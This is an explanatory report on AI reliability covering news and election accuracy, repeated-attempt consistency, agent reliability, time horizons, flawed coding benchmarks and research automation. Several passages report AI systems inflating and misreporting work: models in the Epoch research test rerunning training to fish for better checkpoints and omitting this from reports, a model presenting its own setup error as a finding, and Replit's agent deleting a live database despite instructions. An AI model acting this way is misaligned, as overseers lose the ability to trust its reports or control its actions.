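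The graders knew their subject, but they worked for organizations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism. The study also tested the free versions of the assistants, not the strongest models available. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the BBC's results had improved somewhat since its first round earlier in 2025. The EBU was still citing the October figures in July 2026, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), though they describe products that are more than a year old.

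NPR got a more favourable result in August 2026, when the chatbots it tested correctly debunked false narratives from foreign propaganda about three quarters of the time (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich argued in the article that chatbots should be compared with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral. The EBU study includes no such comparison, so it shows how far the assistants fell short of good journalism but not whether a page of links would have informed their users better.

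### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Voting rules are a hard case for grounding. The facts are public and official, but they differ between states and change between elections, so outdated pages remain on the web. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the firm Dewey Digital, working for Innovating for the Public Good, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features common voter questions. It took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and by late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

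Gardner reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the average for the other four was about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

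The ranking differs sharply from the one on AA-Omniscience, where a Claude model had the highest accuracy, though it may not be the version used in the voting test. Knowing many specialist facts evidently helps little with a deadline that has changed since training. For such questions, search quality and the handling of dates probably matter more than how much the model knows.

Missing answers were also a drawback in the test. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked some questions in both English and Spanish. They got a refusal, an error or no answer for 32% of the questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

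The developers replied to NPR, which covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers accessed Claude partly through an API, the interface that other software uses. Innovating for the Public Good answered that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions.

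OpenAI objected that "the experiment described" was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. This seems to refer to a separate test by NPR, in which reporters pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, some of which said that the user was in a hurry. Declining to recommend a candidate is different from admitting ignorance, but a model that admits ignorance might also give an answer when the user insists, in which case abstention would offer little protection.

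Other election tests in 2026 found higher error rates. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. These figures are not directly comparable because each study used its own questions and an incomplete answer may contain no errors.

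States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search began replacing some written summaries with lists of links from about 2 February 2026, more often for election questions than for others. When the researchers asked the product why, its answer included reducing hallucinations, although a model's explanation of its developer's decisions is weak evidence. A list of links can't misstate a deadline, but voters have to find and read the official page themselves.

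## How often do models fail at tasks they can usually do?

Consistency checks rely on models giving varying answers to the same factual question. Models also vary when they count objects, sort lists and write code, succeeding on one attempt and failing on the next. The usual way of scoring a test hides this variation.

### What a single accuracy score hides

Suppose two models each score 90% on a test of 100 tasks. The first solves 90 of the tasks every time and never solves the other 10. The second has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Someone who knows which 90 tasks the first model can do can stop checking its work on them, whereas the second model could fail on any task. But a user who can recognize a right answer could get the second model to solve nearly every task by retrying, while retrying would not help with the 10 tasks the first model never solves.

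Two measures separate these cases. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Averaged over the 100 tasks, the first model's pass@k and pass^k are both 90% for any k. The second model's pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is 66%.

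In practice nobody knows p. Testers make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often a random choice of k of those attempts would include at least one success, or nothing but successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model gets a question right in 5 of 6 attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. All 15 include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%, but only 5 leave out the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 33%. The ordinary accuracy score, 83%, doesn't show either result.

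The 33% is the right figure to use when averaging over many tasks, rather than the 48% that comes from raising 5/6 to the fourth power. Raising an observed success rate to the fourth power overstates consistency on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

The right measure depends on the job. If a program can test each attempt automatically, failed attempts waste only time and computing, and pass@k is a fair guide. If each customer gets one attempt and nobody checks it, pass^k is more useful to the company.

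### How small error rates compound

Even a 1% error rate can make a long job unreliable, because each step is another chance to fail. If each of n steps fails independently with probability e, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing it correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, that chance is 85% for 16 steps and 37% for 100. To finish 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, a model could fail on only about one step in 10,000.

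Real errors don't follow this formula exactly, because some can be undone. A coding agent that runs its tests and sees a failure can go back and fix the code. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* in 2025. The paper attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Compounding is most dangerous when an error gives no signal, such as when a model misreads a digit and relies on it in every later step.

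A model that fails a question once is also more likely to fail it again, so the chance of at least one failure in 16 attempts at the same question is lower than the formula gives.

### Sixteen attempts at easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, the collection of easy questions that includes the coffee mugs and the neon sign, measures repeated success directly. Kelly and colleagues at Google published it in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question (the seed) and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Other questions in the neon sign's family ask for the colours of the vowels in a phrase and of the second consonants on a whiteboard.

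Each of the 18 models attempted every prompt six times, without search or other tools, for a total of 58,752 attempts. The main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts when it tries each of the four prompts in a family four times. The table shows the five best models, Anthropic's best model and the weakest of the 18, each at its highest tested reasoning setting.

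| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
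| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of tasks right on a single attempt, but average 85.8% when a task counts only if all 16 attempts succeed. Requiring all 16 to succeed also widens small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single attempt and by 29.4 on all 16.

This standard is strict. A model that fails once in the 24 attempts at a family has a single-attempt accuracy of 96% on that family, but a family score of 33%. The top five models average 96.9% accuracy on a single attempt. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 attempts right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because each model fails repeatedly on the same few prompts.

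Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because the best ones succeed in at least one attempt in almost every family. This is a weak test of ability, because a model needs only one success in 16 attempts at four different questions. The stricter test in the second column of the table shows that even the best models have a few prompts they can hardly ever answer.

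### Steady failures and run-to-run failures

On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from prompts it got right only some of the time. The split varies widely by model. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for "at least one of four" and "all four" are only 0.4 points apart, so nearly all its failures are on prompts it consistently gets wrong, about 11 of the 544. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap is 31 points.

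These two kinds of failure need different remedies. Taking the majority answer from several attempts reduces run-to-run failures. If a model is right five times in six and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right about 96% of the time. Like the consistency check, voting does nothing about steady failures.

Rewording a prompt often helps with steady failures, as it does with facts that a model has stored but fails to recall, but the user still can't tell which wording to trust. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, the failures were limited to one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Asking another company's model is a weaker check than it seems, because models tend to fail on the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The 18 models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that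 prompt, and 11 attempts at the other three combined.

Visual errors make up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. The largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to assign these causes, although it is one of the models tested. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, it assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%, so the 73% figure is probably about right.

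Many of the errors would be hard to notice. Fable 5.2 judged that in 40% of the failed cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Models also usually gave no warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers for hedging, so models may hedge just as often when they are right.

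Extra reasoning mostly removes run-to-run failures on questions a model can already answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same 97.9% chance of at least one success in four runs at its low and highest reasoning settings, so the extra reasoning hardly helped with questions it couldn't answer. But its chance of succeeding in all four runs rises from 90.7% to 97.5%, and its family score rises from 74.3% to 92.4%.

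The benefit of a higher reasoning setting depends on the type of question, as with Gemini 4 Carbon earlier. Averaged over the 18 models, the higher setting added 28.5 points to the family score for tasks with strict rules about answer format, but only 1.9 points for counting objects. Some models gain nothing overall. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at its low setting (86.8%) and its highest (85.8%), although it used about twelve times as many reasoning tokens at the highest. Having no reasoning at all is much worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high one.

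### Are people more consistent?

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that were difficult for models, so these rates do not describe ordinary easy questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they applied a similar rule to every variant with seven models. Failure rates on everyday questions of the same kind are presumably lower, but nobody knows by how much. The selection matters less when comparing the newest models, because 16 of the 18 came out after the questions were written. It also doesn't explain the difference between one attempt and 16, although easier questions would make that difference smaller.

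Refusals also count as failures in this score. Safety filters made Claude Opus 5.5 refuse 1.6% of attempts, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

The comparison favors people less than the exam's name suggests. Four people attempted each seed question without calculators, search or other aids. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, 90.8% of their individual answers were right. That high score partly reflects how the questions were chosen, because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. On all 315 candidate questions, 80.3% of people's answers were right.

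On the final seeds, the 18 models averaged about 90% on one attempt, roughly the same as a person, and the top five did better. Nobody asked a person to answer all four variants four times each, so there is no human figure for repeated success. Someone who made independent errors at the measured rate would answer correctly on all 16 attempts about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, if only because they would remember the question. The exam therefore shows that models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people working without aids.

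### Answers that change from day to day

People see this inconsistency when they ask a chatbot the same question on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), Full Fact staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. An answer counted as consistent if it stayed materially the same over time and across different wordings.

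Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The answers to many questions were accurate, and none of the models repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. The study used only 22 questions, too few to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that such failures occur in products people use, on questions about their rights and entitlements.

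Day-to-day changes in a chatbot's answers have more possible causes than variation in a laboratory test. Besides randomness in the choice of tokens, there may be differences in the pages a search engine returns, or the developer may have updated the model. Some answers should also change because the facts have changed. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current. A chatbot that repeats last year's figure every day is consistent but out of date, so consistency is useful only alongside a check on accuracy.

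### Agents on repeated trials

Agents have more chances to go wrong than a chatbot answering one question, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Yao and colleagues introduced the pass^k measure in tau-bench, a 2024 test of agents that use tools while talking with a user.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, went further. The group, based at Princeton University, tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are costly. They defined twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

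(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at the task that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.44 if it succeeds in five attempts out of six.

Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when something minor changes. A tester might make a tool time out, reorder the fields in a database, or write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An ordinary success rate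 would count that deletion and a badly formatted answer as one failure each.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Models from all the main developers had similar scores.

Part of this gap may come from how the score works. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more useful, yet its outcome consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. The consistency score is also higher when an agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and money on each attempt. This matters to anyone who has to budget for an agent or audit or explain what it did, but not to a customer who only needs the result. The flat line therefore suggests that agents' behaviour has remained hard to predict, but it doesn't mean that they fail as often as they did two years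 earlier.

### The length of task depends on the success rate

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how testers run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises, then find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. They can use the same curve to find an 80% horizon.

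*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% success rate on tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long and an 80% success rate on tasks 25 minutes long. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the task by a factor of more than five.

Extrapolating the same curve to higher success rates would put GPT-5's horizon at about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, because if one task in a hundred were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

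A 50% success rate, like the exam scores, combines tasks the model always fails with tasks it fails only on some runs. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at the same constant rate per minute on every task, the 50% horizon would be only about three times as long as the 80% horizon. It is more than five times as long, partly because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the model fails some short ones. Cutting a job into shorter pieces therefore improves reliability less than the simple compounding formula predicts.

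Horizons have since grown quickly. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 14 and a half hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. METR then corrected a calculation error, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the best public models 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the ratio between these models' 50% and 80% horizons lies between GPT-5's and Opus 4.6's, they could complete tasks of roughly two to five hours with 80% success.

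Individual horizons deserve some scepticism. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In that range, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. GPT-5's 25-minute horizon is therefore less precise than it looks, and the extrapolation to 90% is even less reliable.

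The human completion times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research work.

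The trend is more robust than the individual figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, and Kinniment and colleagues now estimate it at about 3.6 months. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If that holds and the doubling time doesn't change, tasks that the best models complete half the time today will reach an 80% success rate in roughly 9 to 14 months. Extrapolating the curve for GPT-5 suggests that reaching 99% would take more than two years.

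## Why do high test scores not guarantee good results in real use?

The questions on most benchmarks, like the tasks METR uses to calculate time horizons, come with clear instructions and a way to check the result. Ordinary work rarely has both. A customer may forget to mention something important, or a colleague may reject code for reasons nobody wrote down. A model that scores above 90% on a test can do badly in either situation.

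A model can fail in real use because it lacks an ability, and the user can do little about that. It can also fail because it lacks information that a test would have supplied, which the user can often add in a sentence. Researchers can tell which is the cause by supplying the missing information and repeating the task, but it is worth checking first that the test score was right.

### Faulty tests and memorized answers

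SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI coding from August 2024, when OpenAI published it, until early 2026. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the patch fixes the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

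In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

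Most of these flaws led the tests to reject patches that worked. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so working patches that used another name failed. Other tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. In one case, a programmer's original patch had fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked for all three.

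Such flaws make models look worse than they are, but contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes them look better. The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public, and many developers train models on public code. When given only the ID of one problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the exact fix. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could recite details of at least some problems.

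OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not mention. In its written-out reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.

The engineers' figure amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass those only by luck or from memory, the highest score it could reach without either would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. When scores are that close to the limit, a gain of a point or two could easily come from better memory.

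The 16% is higher than the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that the projects had accepted the original fixes, but a test can accept the original fix and still reject other good ones. Epoch AI now grades the benchmark "Flawed" on its review page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even if the leading model passed every sound task, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

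One reason is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks judged this the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro, while the figure from OpenAI's AI-assisted review was 4.1%. The benchmark therefore overstates models' ability on some tasks. It also understates their ability on others, and the overall score doesn't show which effect is larger.

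### Code that works but that nobody would merge

Even a perfect test of this kind checks only what a program does. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which patches to merge into an open-source project's official code, also care whether other people can read a patch and build on it.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as a measure of how much such decisions vary and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

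After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some objections concerned style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the tests had missed that the patch didn't solve the original problem or broke other code.

METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a person who submits a patch usually revises it after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions would probably remove many of the remaining problems. METR did favor the models in one way by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The acceptance rate also rose more slowly over time than test scores, but this result was uncertain and was not statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field at their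 release.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bases its scores on maintainers' judgement of what makes a good patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed what a good patch must do and marked some requirements as blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points for all the requirements.

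One task was to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

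The benchmark's second version has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements a programmer should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug and a related part of the program has the same bug, a thorough programmer fixes both. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the new version revealed differences between models that had looked similar before.

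| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. This score is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points on minor issues, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

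These figures are hard for outsiders to check. When Cognition launched FrontierCode, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, because it wanted to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the previous version with the grade "Not enough info".

Some of these failures come from missing information. If a model follows a project's naming rules once they are written down, it had lacked only the rules. The second bug is a harder case because the user may not know about it and so can't mention it, which means the model must be able to find it without being told.

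### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A benchmark question normally gives the model all the details in one message, but people often start with a vague request and add details as they see the answers. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers performance. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving mathematical word problems, into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed the pieces one turn at a time.

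When the instructions were split into pieces and given over several turns, performance was on average 39% lower than with the complete instructions, across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message, as a list, the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the instructions over several turns rather than from splitting them up.

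Running each task repeatedly separated the loss into two parts. Aptitude, the score a model reached in its best tenth of runs, fell by about 15%. Unreliability, the gap between a model's good and bad runs, more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less dependably.

The main reason was that models answered too early. When a detail was missing, they assumed one and proposed a complete solution. When the real detail arrived, they tended to patch the old solution instead of starting again. By the last turn, a model had all the information it needed but failed to use it properly. Users can often avoid the problem by starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

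The models in that study are now old, and the loss may be smaller in the newest ones. HalluHard tested somewhat later models, and their hallucination rates also rose as conversations went on in the three subjects that required citations.

Recovery is harder when the earlier turns contain something false. Dutta and colleagues had found that Llama 3.2 3B often recovered a fact once they removed the conversation in which it had accepted a wrong answer. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) compared more ways of recovering, using seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In each conversation, the user insisted on a wrong answer with growing force and then stopped pressing. For one question, the user insisted that toads and frogs are different species, although toads are frogs.

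Shnaidman measured what remained of the pressure as a difference in probability:

Δ = p(wrong answer after the attempt to recover) − p(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

Δ is zero if the earlier conversation no longer affects the model's answers. After the user asked Mistral 7B to ignore the earlier pressure, Δ was still 0.66 on the harder set of questions. The next table shows in how many of the 14 cases (seven models, two question sets) each remedy brought a model's answers back close to those in a fresh conversation.

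| Remedy | Earlier conversation | Cases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| User takes the claim back, a system message warns about it, or the model checks its own answer | Kept in full | 2–3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary of the conversation | Replaced | 11 of 14 |
| Fresh statement of the facts of the task | Replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Deleting the turns that contain the pressure | Removed | 14 of 14 |

The perfect score in the last row is almost guaranteed, because deleting those turns largely recreates the fresh conversation. The results for summaries are more informative and suggest that software can keep much of what a conversation established without keeping the false claim's influence.

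Adding trusted evidence also worked well, raising accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9% with the whole conversation still in context. However, the evidence came from the benchmarks, so it was always relevant and correct, which real search results are not. It is also unclear how far any of these findings apply to frontier models. Among the models tested, size alone did not guarantee a small Δ. The largest, Qwen2.5 14B, had a small Δ on one set of questions and 0.27 on the other.

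### When a member of the public is the user

Laban and colleagues used simulated users, but real users may leave out the most important detail or misunderstand the reply. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial led by University of Oxford researchers that tested this with medical advice.

In a study of 1,298 people in the UK, doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person with symptoms. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to a control group that used whatever method they normally would.

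When given the scenarios directly, the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%. On both measures, people using the models did no better than the control group.

In the conversations, participants often gave the chatbot only some of the symptoms. Chatbots sometimes mentioned a relevant condition but also suggested wrong ones, or the participant left the relevant condition out of the final answer. More medical knowledge would have helped little, because the models recognized nearly all the conditions when given the full description.

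In real use, a model may not be told about a symptom. Doctors face the same problem and solve it by asking questions. Tests that supply the whole scenario do not measure a model's ability to do this.

All three models are now well out of date, so the trial can't show how people would do with a chatbot from late 2026. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. The trial's lesson about testing should last longer: a developer who wants to know whether a new model helps patients has to test it with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict how real people fared. This is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the exact size of the loss that Laban and colleagues measured.

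### Work without an answer key

Research is hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Epoch AI therefore asked models to make a discovery that people had already made but that the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a better method of post-training, each with 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their work with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

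On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and with the same training time it achieved 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models described their results more favorably in their reports. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points, even if the method does nothing. The records of their work show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the extra runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's left them out.

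Both reports also described their methods in detail but did not make clear that these were old, ineffective or both. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, someone who assigns this kind of work to a model has to check the experiments as well as read the report.

Epoch then looked at how the models did when they had the missing idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while the study was under way, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it did not mention the technique in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

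In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote each paper, and so knew its problem best, judged the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

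Two papers and one training technique are a small sample, and models have produced original results in mathematics. But a model can use a proof-checking program to find out whether a proof is valid, and no comparable tool exists to check whether an experiment was worth running. The tasks Kinniment and colleagues used to measure time horizons also had checkable answers.

Office work also depends on judgement, though usually less than research does. Epoch tried to automate some of its own, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, in a test of six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On every task, Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

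One of the errors resembles those in the research test. While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect the setup.

Newer models still do worse in real use than their test scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others in November. None met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

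### Fast gains on realistic work

Results on realistic work are improving quickly but started low. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

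Part of that rise came from the Center for AI Safety giving the newer models better scaffolding, the software that supplies an agent with tools and manages its work. This supports METR's view that a poor result with one setup doesn't establish what a model can do. It also means that a company using the same model with weaker software may get worse results than a published score suggests.

An average can also hide individual tasks that a model already does well enough. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

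## How large are the gaps between languages?

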